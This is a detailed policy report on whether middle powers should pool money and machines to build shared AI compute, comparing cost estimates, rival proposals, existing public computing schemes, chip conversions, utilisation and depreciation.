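In December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had a capacity of more than 200 megawatts and was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had nearly 500 megawatts online within 18 months. The biggest sites have probably grown since then, so one gigawatt is a reasonable size for a new centre meant to compete with them.

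The best cost estimate is from *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), which puts 3 million chips of this generation at $275–300 billion, including the data centres. That is $92,000–100,000 per chip, including an allowance for governments' inexperience in building such sites. At about two kilowatts per chip, a one-gigawatt site holds 500,000 chips, or 1.25 million H100-equivalents.

The table uses $95,000 per chip and divides the bill equally among ten middle powers:

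| | 100,000 chips (Abilene in December 2025) | 500,000 chips (one gigawatt) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centre | $9.5 billion | $47.5 billion |
| Yearly cost over four years | $2.4 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Yearly electricity, at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour | $0.1 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Yearly contribution per country | $250 million | $1.26 billion |

The larger site would cost $12.6 billion a year, more than ten times what EuroHPC spends in an average year. Each country would pay almost as much as all of CERN's members combined. Under CERN's formula, the richest member would pay up to $3.1 billion, and a country with 3% of the group's income would pay roughly $380 million.

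In return, the members would have a machine that could train a model with 10²⁷ operations in a little over three weeks. Such a training run would use about 160 times the computation in the 70-billion-parameter example and would be within the range that Belfield expected for frontier models between 2025 and 2028. The table leaves out researchers' salaries, data and administration.

Some earlier forecasts were much lower. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the hardware for a leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. It assumed that costs would keep growing 1.9-fold a year, as they had in the past, but warned that this method was unreliable. At $95,000 per chip, the cost of Abilene's hardware had already passed the 2026 projection by the end of 2025.

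The growth rate matters more than the starting price. If it held for four years, members would need 13 times the starting price to replace their cluster with another at the frontier. Spending can't grow that fast for long, but a centre with steady dues like CERN's would soon fall behind.

### The main versions

| Plan | Members | Cost | Owner | Access | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European research centre | EU states | Proposals of €100 billion over five to seven years | Public bodies | European researchers | Not settled |
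| US-led allied partnership | United States, allies in Europe and Asia, Canada, Australia, AI companies | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Governments and companies | Partner countries, with the United States first | American agencies protect sites in the United States |
| Compute Coalition | United States, its allies and other democracies | Mostly private money | Mostly companies | Mostly paying customers | Shared standards for data centres |
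| "Bridge power" partnership | Middle powers, to be decided | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | Members | Members, probably under licence | As little foreign-owned compute as possible |
| Middle-power company | EU, Canada, Australia | $500 billion over four years | Mostly governments, through shares | Members, then outsiders who pay | Members' national security authorities |

### A European laboratory

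Von der Leyen raised the idea in 2024, when she proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. Belfield mentions press reports, also from 2024, that the Commission was considering proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. That would be €14–20 billion a year, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt site and the people to use it.

The Commission launched a pilot, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, about a thousandth of the €100 billion. RAISE is a virtual institute that brings together researchers, data, computing power and funding so that scientists can develop AI and use it in their own fields. It follows CERN in pooling resources for science, but it has no central shared machine.

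A virtual institute may suit most scientists better, since few need to train a frontier model. But it would not give European governments their own frontier model, which is the purpose of the larger proposals.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield prefers to compare AI with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and Lockheed Martin. Allies joined in three tiers, which differed in how much a country paid, how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and how early it got its aircraft. Belfield puts the initial cost at $400 billion and acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

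The AI project would start with a pilot in which partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would build a larger cluster with each new generation of chips. Later, chipmakers might sell their newest chips to the project first, or only to the project, so companies would have to join to train the largest models. Belfield says this is not a ban on private training, but it would have much the same effect on a company that couldn't buy the chips.

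Users could send questions to the model on central servers. Alternatively, the project could give copies to licensed companies or public agencies in each country to adapt for local use. Belfield compares this to sending reactor fuel from a central enrichment plant to power stations. Inspectors would have to check that nobody copied the model or retrained it for something dangerous.

Belfield wants the centre to meet level 4 or 5 on the five-level scale that the think tank RAND uses to rank protection for AI models. Those levels are meant to protect against foreign governments, and in 2024 no AI company reached level 3. Staff might need security clearances and permission to travel, and might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield expects these rules to slow research and make recruitment harder.

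To decide whether the effort is worthwhile, Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities:

| Quality | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy, or wide acceptance as fair | Allied | National | Private |
| Protection against theft of the model | National | Allied | Private |
| Thorough safety testing before use | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a harmful race | Allied | Private | National |
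| Low risk of violent conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk that the owner abuses the AI | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

The allied project comes first on five of the seven criteria, but the scores are one researcher's judgements, and the high score for legitimacy is hard to reconcile with how Belfield expects the project to work. The American government would probably make the decisions, and allies could complain or leave. Canadians or Koreans would then have little more control over the allied project than over a purely American one. Feasibility also deserves more weight than the other criteria, because a project that never starts brings none of the other benefits.

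### Two plans for middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, call middle powers "bridge powers". They argue that the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people will use it, so ten countries that train one together can split the cost ten ways. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

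The proposed partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than the number of members, and would also use computing facilities such as JUPITER and the planned gigafactories. Members could contribute money, machines, data or staff. The founders would decide whether everyone got the same rights to the resulting models or whether rights depended on contributions. Appointed managers would run the work while member states oversaw them, to avoid the long search for consensus that has slowed other international projects.

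Leicht's plan is much larger and more definite. He wrote it in June 2026, just after the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. The government was worried about cybersecurity at home, but the shutdown had the side effect of cutting off its allies. Leicht concludes that if frontier AI is as important as it seems and American supply is this unreliable, other countries may need their own frontier AI, whatever it costs.

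He puts the cost at $500 billion over four years, or $12.5 billion a year for each of ten equal partners. The total annual cost of $125 billion is about 0.5% of the combined economic output of the EU, Canada and Australia. A little over half of the money would pay for chips and data centres, and about $25 billion would buy up teams from existing companies, such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The project would be organised like a private AI lab, and each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it.

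Leicht worries most about members leaving. The United States could offer a member data centres and easier access to chips to drop out. He therefore wants members to commit most of their resources irrevocably at the start. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees.

Leicht has long been sceptical of such projects, and says readers can treat this one either as a plan or as proof that it would never work. The second reading is easier to defend, because the partners would be buying 3 million American-designed chips for a project that the US government might want to stop.

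### The Compute Coalition

Carnegie's *The Compute Coalition* (June 2026) avoids most of these problems because it does not propose a joint centre. Its coalition would be a "loose network" in which companies build most of the data centres. Member governments would speed up permits and grid connections, review each other's investments faster and agree on common rules for testing models. The United States could also give members preferential access to chips, on terms it had negotiated with them.

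The case for spreading data centres across countries depends on how quickly they can be built. In the financial model, the United Arab Emirates and the United States are the best places to build, with average times of about 22 and 24 months from approval to first operation. But if American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. American companies would then have good reason to build in allied countries.

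A host country could tax a data centre, inspect it and require its owner to work with local firms. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would give a country or bloc leverage, if it could credibly threaten to switch the machines off. Making that threat would be risky for a single country, because investors would build their next data centres elsewhere.

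The coalition is the cheapest plan for taxpayers and the easiest to start, since it needs no treaty or common budget, but it also shares the least. A Finnish university would have no right to GPU-hours on an American company's machine in Finland, and a country with no data centres would gain nothing directly.

### What governments have signed

The actual agreements are much more modest. Britain and Canada signed a memorandum in January 2024 promising to explore ways of sharing computing power. *Canada forges deals with Europe in search for new AI allies* (Osman and Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Canada signed agreements on AI and quantum technology with the EU, Germany and Britain in December 2025, and expected to announce another with Britain on compute infrastructure that week. Canada signed the EU agreement before it joined EuroHPC.

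The alliance with Germany is meant partly to encourage partnerships between companies. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, gave the example of Cohere and the German software company SAP, which sell AI models and applications together. In April, Fortune (2026) described a deal between Cohere and Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer, as a sign that middle powers were becoming a counterweight to the United States and China. Neither commercial arrangement gives researchers in one country the right to use machines in the other.

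The French national computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are working on ways to train a model across France and Britain while each country keeps its own data, according to an article on the OECD's AI website. This could make pooling easier to accept, but it won't turn several small machines into one large one. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites.

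The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* finds a rapid increase in technology agreements between middle powers, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to promote more cooperation. But funding is still national in scale. Canada's entire 890 million Canadian dollar programme for a public AI supercomputer would cover about half of one country's yearly share of the cost of the one-gigawatt site.

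### Whether cooperation matters without construction

Leicht mainly argues that cooperation without massive construction changes little. He says a country that wants AI no foreign government can take away has to compete at the frontier with methods known to work, and that "anything else is sovereignty theatre". Broadband Breakfast's *Europe's 'Middle Powers' Face Structural Challenges in AI Race* (2026) reported that speakers at a Carnegie conference in May 2026, including Leicht, also discussed Europe's lack of scale, especially in large data centres.

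Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that scattered national projects change little, but doubts that building a shared centre is the answer. American companies planned more than $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, which no coalition of middle powers could match. The paper recommends that governments buy cloud services and chips jointly instead. Ten governments negotiating together could get better terms than each would alone, and could start without building anything.

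Countries also need a purpose for building a computing centre. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht considers several reasons for a country to want its own compute, such as running sensitive services at home, and finds that buying a lot of it is not the best way to serve any of them. A hospital system that must keep working during a dispute with Washington, for example, needs a modest local cluster and a model that can't be withdrawn, which is a much smaller project than a frontier lab.

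Other writers want middle powers to use the leverage they already have. In the essay *The Future's Not Set*, guywj takes up Judith Dada's proposal that countries bargain together for access to American models. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines, South Korea makes the memory that AI chips need, and Canada and Norway have energy. This leverage takes little to assemble, but the United States could try to win over the suppliers one at a time.

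*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can lead in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments, even if others build it. By October 2026, Leicht saw promise in combining Europe's industrial data and expertise with American models. The economist Cristina Caffarra replied in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that this would only deepen Europe's dependence. The Fable 5 shutdown supports her concern, since a factory that relies on an American model could suddenly lose access to it.

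### Safety, racing and access

Supporters hope that a joint centre would develop AI more carefully than companies do. Abecassis and colleagues want responsible development to be one of its main goals, partly to attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of private labs. Belfield expects partner governments to demand risk assessments and test results before they agree to a large training run. Paying for the model would give governments a good claim to see this evidence, so they would not have to rely, as customers do, on what a company chooses to publish.

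However, good security would limit outside scrutiny. Giving more independent researchers access to the model's parameters increases the number of people who could steal them. Each additional country also gives spies more targets. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. As a compromise, the centre could let outsiders run experiments on its own computers without taking a copy of the model.

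A joint centre reduces racing only if it replaces competing projects. Belfield's partnership might do that among Western companies, because it could control who gets the newest chips. It would also concentrate a great deal of power in one project. Belfield thinks a training run would be harder to hide in a project with many partners, which could reassure China. But China would still be shut out of the best chips and might feel more threatened.

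A middle-power lab would be one more competitor. Abecassis and colleagues hope it would start a "race to the top", in which developers compete for scarce researchers by acting responsibly. This is less likely under Leicht's version, because the lab would copy the structure and methods of existing labs while starting behind them, so its managers would be under pressure to skip slow safety tests.

Members would have fairer access than non-members. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a group of governments with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold a model from the rest of the world. But none of these plans gives countries in the Compute Desert a definite share of the machine time. The founders could reserve a share for them, as CERN's members might for visiting scientists, but they would have to write it into the agreement before all the machine time was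 allocated.

### The difficulty of catching up

In June 2025, when Abilene received its first chips, the Commission was collecting ideas for gigafactories. Six months later Abilene was running 100,000 chips and the Commission was still preparing its formal call. The owners of a ten-member centre would also have to agree on a host, a budget and voting rules. Based on the cost of delay in Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's model, each year lost on a one-gigawatt site would cost them about $5.4 billion, more than four times one member's yearly contribution.

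Pooling existing machines would not close the gap. In a partial dataset used by Abecassis and colleagues, the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, while the other G7 countries had 79,000 between them. Two months later, Abilene alone had more than three times that smaller total.

Talent looks more promising. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but that includes people who left for California long ago and may not want to return. Money and chips don't guarantee success either. Leicht notes that Meta's AI lab has struggled and that xAI now rents compute to Anthropic.

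Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership could succeed with less compute by choosing its research well. They cite Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht thinks relying on new methods is unlikely to succeed, because a rich American lab would probably find them first or copy them. He also thinks the low training costs quoted for Chinese models are misleading, since they leave out the experiments before the final run.

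A centre for safety research could be much smaller. Ten thousand chips would cost about $950 million, or $25 million a year for each of ten countries, including electricity. At 70% utilisation, the chips would supply 61 million GPU-hours a year, more than twenty times what the Alignment Project's cloud credits would buy. Researchers would mostly have to study open models, which trail the best closed ones by some months, unless companies agreed to let them test newer models there.

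## How much was built, who can use it, and why some plans stalled

No group of countries has built a joint frontier centre, but several smaller schemes have machines that people use every day. In the table below, "foreign" means outside the country where the machine is located. Dates after "yes" show when a scheme reached a stage, and dates after "no" or "none" show how recent the latest evidence is.

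| Scheme | Announced | Legal body in place | Money committed | Machines running | Foreign users served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | By 2018 | Yes, 2018 | About €7 billion, 2021 | Yes, December 2021 | Yes, December 2021 |
| ICAIN | January 2024 | None confirmed, July 2026 | No published budget, July 2026 | Yes, borrowed, 2024 | Yes, 2024 |
| NAIRR (United States) | By January 2024 | Yes, NSF, January 2024 | $35 million for operations, September 2026 | Yes, contributed, January 2024 | No direct route, September 2026 |
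| AIRR (Britain) | By January 2025 | Yes, UKRI, by January 2026 | Over £350 million, up to 2030 | Yes, by January 2026 | No, July 2026 |
| IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | Yes, March 2024 | ₹103.7 billion, March 2024 | Yes, March 2025 | No subsidised route, October 2026 |
| Cineca's hours for Africa | February 2026 | Yes, existing bodies, February 2026 | 1.5 million GPU-hours, February 2026 | Yes, existing, February 2026 | None reported, June 2026 |
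| AI gigafactories | February 2025 | Yes, EuroHPC, January 2026 | €1 billion from the EU, July 2026 | No, December 2026 | No, December 2026 |
| WAICO | July 2025 | Agreement signed, July 2026 | None stated, August 2026 | No, August 2026 | No, August 2026 |
| Global Fund for AI | September 2024 | No, November 2026 | None, November 2026 | No, November 2026 | No, November 2026 |
| Africa AI Fund | April 2025 | No, January 2026 | None settled, January 2026 | No, January 2026 | No, January 2026 |
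| Joint frontier centre | 2024 | No, December 2026 | None, December 2026 | No, December 2026 | No, December 2026 |

Only EuroHPC and ICAIN have clearly served foreign users, and on very different scales. By January 2026, EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). A node is one server, and many EuroHPC nodes have no GPUs, so this total can't be converted into GPU-hours. EuroHPC's foreign users are mostly other Europeans. EuroHPC JU (2026) promises access to scientists and companies "no matter where in Europe they are located", but this doesn't extend to researchers in places like Nairobi. ICAIN does serve those researchers, but only through a handful of pilots.

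The number of AI Factories also overstates how much has been built. In January 2026, ten of the 19 were still waiting for a new machine. Another six were temporarily offering older EuroHPC machines while they bought or prepared new ones. The last three relied on JUPITER, Alice Recoque and Daedalus, a Greek machine still being installed. Only eight EuroHPC supercomputers were operating that month, though EuroHPC had procured 12 by February. EuroHPC JU reports later progress with LISA, an upgrade to Leonardo that entered the world supercomputer ranking in November.

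### What the machines add up to

Leonardo, in Italy, is a good machine for showing how chip counts convert, because its chips are a generation older than the H100. It has 13,824 of them, customised versions of Nvidia's A100. A standard A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak, and an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion. Dividing the first by the second gives the value of one A100:

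624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.315

Multiplying by the number of chips gives the value of the machine:

0.315 × 13,824 = about 4,360 H100-equivalents

The customised chips are slightly faster than the standard A100, so the true figure is somewhat higher. The figures for JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI need no such adjustment, because their GH200 chips have about the same peak speed as the H100. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* also counts GH200s and H100s together.

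| Machines | Chips | H100-equivalents | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC's eight older machines, January 2026 | 30,324 | About 10,000 | Rough, because the chips are mixed |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | About 24,000 | Good |
| Alps | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 | Good |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | About 5,400 | Good |
| IndiaAI pool, March 2026 | 38,231 offered | At least 12,000 offered | Poor, because some chips may not be installed |
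| Cassava, South Africa | 3,000 reported | About 3,000 if they match the H100 | Poor |
| Five public machines in Africa, September 2025 | 148 | About 32 | Good for these five |
| AI gigafactories, December 2026 | None | None (600,000 planned) | Good |

The four European rows for running machines add up to about 50,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of what OpenAI's Abilene site had in December 2025 and a twelfth of what the gigafactories would have at their minimum size.

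India's figure is the most doubtful, because the 38,000 GPUs that PIB called "onboarded" in February 2026 can include chips not yet installed. By June 2025, suppliers had installed only about half of the GPUs approved in the first two bidding rounds (about 17,300 of 34,333), according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

Even with an exact chip count, the conversion to H100 equivalents depends on the type of arithmetic. The H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit operations as at 16-bit ones, but AMD's MI250X, the GPU in Finland's LUMI, runs both at the same speed. Each MI250X therefore counts as 0.19 of an H100 on the 8-bit measure and 0.39 on the 16-bit one, so LUMI appears about twice as large on the 16-bit measure. Epoch AI prefers the 8-bit measure in *AI Chip Sales* because the big AI labs now widely use 8-bit operations for both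 training and running models, but it warns that real performance can differ from the specifications. Cineca (2026), which runs the Nvidia-based Leonardo, reports that AMD's processors were less effective in meeting the demand for AI computing.

Shares of the world total are even less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, while Liang's count of large data centres implies about 44 million by the middle of the year. Growth explains only part of the gap. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace 15 million would have grown to only about 26 million by mid-2026. A public machine's share of the world's compute could therefore be about 1.7 times as large under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

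### What the working schemes have in common

Some schemes have progressed further partly because they are older. EuroHPC took about three years from its founding to its first users, and the gigafactory plan is not yet two years old. The gigafactories are late, but they have a law, some money and an open tender. The two proposed funds are in a weaker position because they have neither money nor an organisation that could spend it.

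Legal status matters most for joint purchases, because a scheme that buys machines needs a body able to sign contracts. EuroHPC can order a supercomputer in its own name and hold the host to an agreement, while nobody can yet sign for the Africa AI Fund. WAICO has a founding agreement but no announced money for machines. Legal status matters much less for lending. ICAIN operated without a confirmed legal entity because CSCS already owned the machine that ICAIN's researchers used.

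Members also have a stronger reason to pay when the payment gets them machine time, as it does in EuroHPC. Garrido-Merchán likewise considers an arrangement unstable if what members must give is unrelated to what they receive. Donors to the Global Fund for AI would receive no computing time. The companies and agencies that supply NAIRR don't receive any either, yet it ran for more than two and a half years on their voluntary contributions. They may hope to win future customers or please a government they work with every day. Those motives are probably weaker when the users live in another country.

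The host's existing staff and power supply made ICAIN's quick start possible. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) notes that second-hand chips are of little use without power, cooling, networking and people who know how to operate them. A donor that shipped its old GPUs to a poorer country would be supplying only part of a working cluster. Even a capable host can be held up by slow purchasing. EuroHPC chose its AI Factory sites from among established computing centres, but most were still waiting for new hardware in January 2026.

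Finally, a scheme needs people who are ready to apply. CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI, reports that nearly 7,000 people across Europe have used 140 million GPU-hours on the machine. India's government had a large pool of machines running before enough users were ready. AISCA, by contrast, had African applicants waiting before it had opened a formal call.

Having a government budget already approved matches the pattern in the table at least as well as any of these conditions. EuroHPC, NAIRR, AIRR and IndiaAI all had one and have running machines. ICAIN is again the exception, and the gigafactories are too new to judge. There are only eleven schemes, and several share the same advantages, so it isn't possible to tell which condition mattered most.

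### How busy public machines are

Cineca publishes unusually clear figures on how much its computers are used. Its *Hardware Utilization* reports that they were available 95% of the time in 2025 and in use about 73% of the time. These averages cover three systems, including some for ordinary scientific computing, so Leonardo's rate may differ. EuroHPC calls distributed the largest share of the hours, and projects that study or use AI received more hours than any other kind. At 73%, Leonardo would supply about 28 million H100-equivalent hours a year.

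India's usage rate is much lower, though reports disagree on the figure. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) says users were running only a fifth of the GPUs on the portal in March 2026. A month earlier, the Takshashila Institution had counted 15,114 GPUs in use by just over 300 users, about 40% of the pool. The higher figure may include GPUs that the government had assigned to projects but nobody was running yet. The letter to suppliers that The Economic Times saw also distinguished between assigned GPUs and running ones.

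Both figures are far below Cineca's. If a fifth of India's 38,231 GPUs are in use, the pool supplies about 67 million GPU-hours a year. Raising the rate to 73% would add about 178 million hours a year without buying more chips. That increase is more than 70 times Shikoh Gitau's estimate of Africa's yearly demand.

Computing centres usually count a GPU as in use when a job has reserved it, even if the program spends half its time waiting for data, so a GPU counted as busy may be doing little useful work. An engineer who doubles the speed of a badly written program gives its user as much extra computing time as a second machine would. This is another reason to value ICAIN's technical help.

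### How quickly the chips lose value

Epoch AI estimates that chips' computing performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a government with a fixed budget could wait a year and buy a machine about 40% more powerful.

The later machine would still fall behind. If the world's stock of compute tripled in that year, as it did in 2025, the machine's share of the total would be less than half of what the earlier one's would have been at the start. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading machines doubled every nine months, driven about equally by more chips and faster ones. Owners of the largest systems keep adding chips, while most public programmes buy a machine once and replace it years later.

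Sources disagree about how long ageing AI chips keep their commercial value. In December 2025, Princeton CITP reported that H100s were renting for $2.10 an hour and A100s for $1.35, which it considered barely above the cost of running them. It expected the much more efficient Blackwell chips to make H100s uneconomic wherever power was scarce. *What happens to old AI chips* (Ma, 2025) reported an analyst's opposing view that older chips stay useful and lose value slowly.

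Rental prices have so far supported the analyst's view. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. It also found that H100s could still offer the best value for some training jobs. At the March price and 70% utilisation, each chip brings in about $14,400 a year. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) multiplies the price of the chips by about 1.7 to allow for servers, networking and bulk discounts. By that method, an H100 bought at its release price cost about $58,000 as part of a cluster. Renting out even an old one recovers about a quarter of that in a year, before electricity and staff costs.

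However, high rental prices for older chips may only reflect a shortage, and Princeton CITP's prediction could still come true once enough new chips are available. A public centre should care more about what its users can do with its chips than about their rental price. A fine-tuning job that ran well on an A100 in 2023 still runs well on one today, but a team trying to match the newest models needs new chips every few years.

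### Whether compute is the main shortage

The best evidence that researchers lack compute comes from places where many already know how to use it. GENCI, the French national computing agency, processed 2,489 applications for computing time in 2025, with requests for 171 million GPU-hours. Meeting all these requests would take about 28,000 GPUs at 70% utilisation. This is an upper estimate of what applicants would use, because they may ask for more than they need if they expect reviewers to cut their requests. CSC also reports consistently high demand for LUMI's GPUs.

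Companies can also receive large grants of computing time. Four start-ups won 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo in an EU competition (EuroHPC JU, 2025). That is almost as much as India had approved for 237 projects by August 2026.

The comparison with India and Africa suggests that something else is holding many users back. French researchers requested 18 times as many GPU-hours as India approved, and 68 times as many as Gitau thought all of Africa needed. The French figure counts requests rather than approvals, and India charges its users, but those differences can hardly explain the whole gap. Telecom Live attributes India's idle GPUs to slow deployment, slow allocation and the poor finances of the companies that would use them, none of which is a lack of technical skill. A start-up that can't afford the remaining 60% of the price would benefit more from a larger subsidy than from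 more chips.

Manouan and colleagues write that Africa's late start in AI does not come from "a lack of talent or ambition". They blame poor access to computing and cloud services, among other things, though their list of barriers also includes a shortage of people with scientific and technical training. They don't measure how much each barrier matters. The UN Advisory Body's expert survey ranked lack of compute second, but the ranking doesn't show how much more people would accomplish with another 1,000 GPU-hours.

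The shortages also depend on each other. Stinckwich and colleagues pointed out that an open licence alone doesn't make a model accessible. Compute alone may also achieve little where data and expertise are lacking. Scarce compute can reduce demand, because students who have never had a GPU don't learn to plan projects that need one. Gitau's 2.5 million hours may therefore be a fair estimate of what African teams could use at first, but far too low for what they would use after five years of steady access.

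Compute is probably the main shortage for experienced groups in France or Finland. In most countries that have few machines, shortages of money, training, data and reliable electricity seem to matter at least as much. A scheme could test this by giving some applicants computing time alone and others the same time plus an engineer's help, then comparing how much each group used and produced.

### Cheaper models and rising use

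More efficient AI techniques are another reason to doubt that countries need large shared machines. Manouan and colleagues credit DeepSeek with techniques that reduced the memory and processing needed to train and run large models. If this continues, a university might be able to do work on one server that would once have needed a national facility. A government that had bought a large machine based on older requirements could then struggle to find enough work for it.

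The usual reply is that people use more of something when it gets cheaper. If each answer takes a fifth of the computation but people ask for ten times as many, total demand for computation doubles. The rental market is consistent with this. SemiAnalysis describes strong demand from many uses and says customers are competing to pay $14 an hour for a newer Nvidia B200 chip.

Much of the growth comes from running models, including agents, which work in many steps and may call a model hundreds of times for one request. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. These figures measure supply, not demand, but they show that newer chips improve faster at running agents than their H100-equivalents suggest. An older public machine may therefore be worse at running agents than its position in the scale table implies.

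Commercial demand affects how much compute public-interest users can afford, though it doesn't prove that they need more. A fund with $1 million could rent 588,000 H100 hours at the October 2025 price, but only 426,000 at the March 2026 price. More efficient models would make up for this if they reduced the hours needed for each task by more than about 28%. That seems likely for a ministry that wants to summarise documents, but less so for a laboratory trying to train a new model.

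The reply also strengthens the case for permanent shared services like EGI's over awards of computing time that end with a project. The gigafactory tender moves in this direction by reserving part of the public hours for ready-made AI services.
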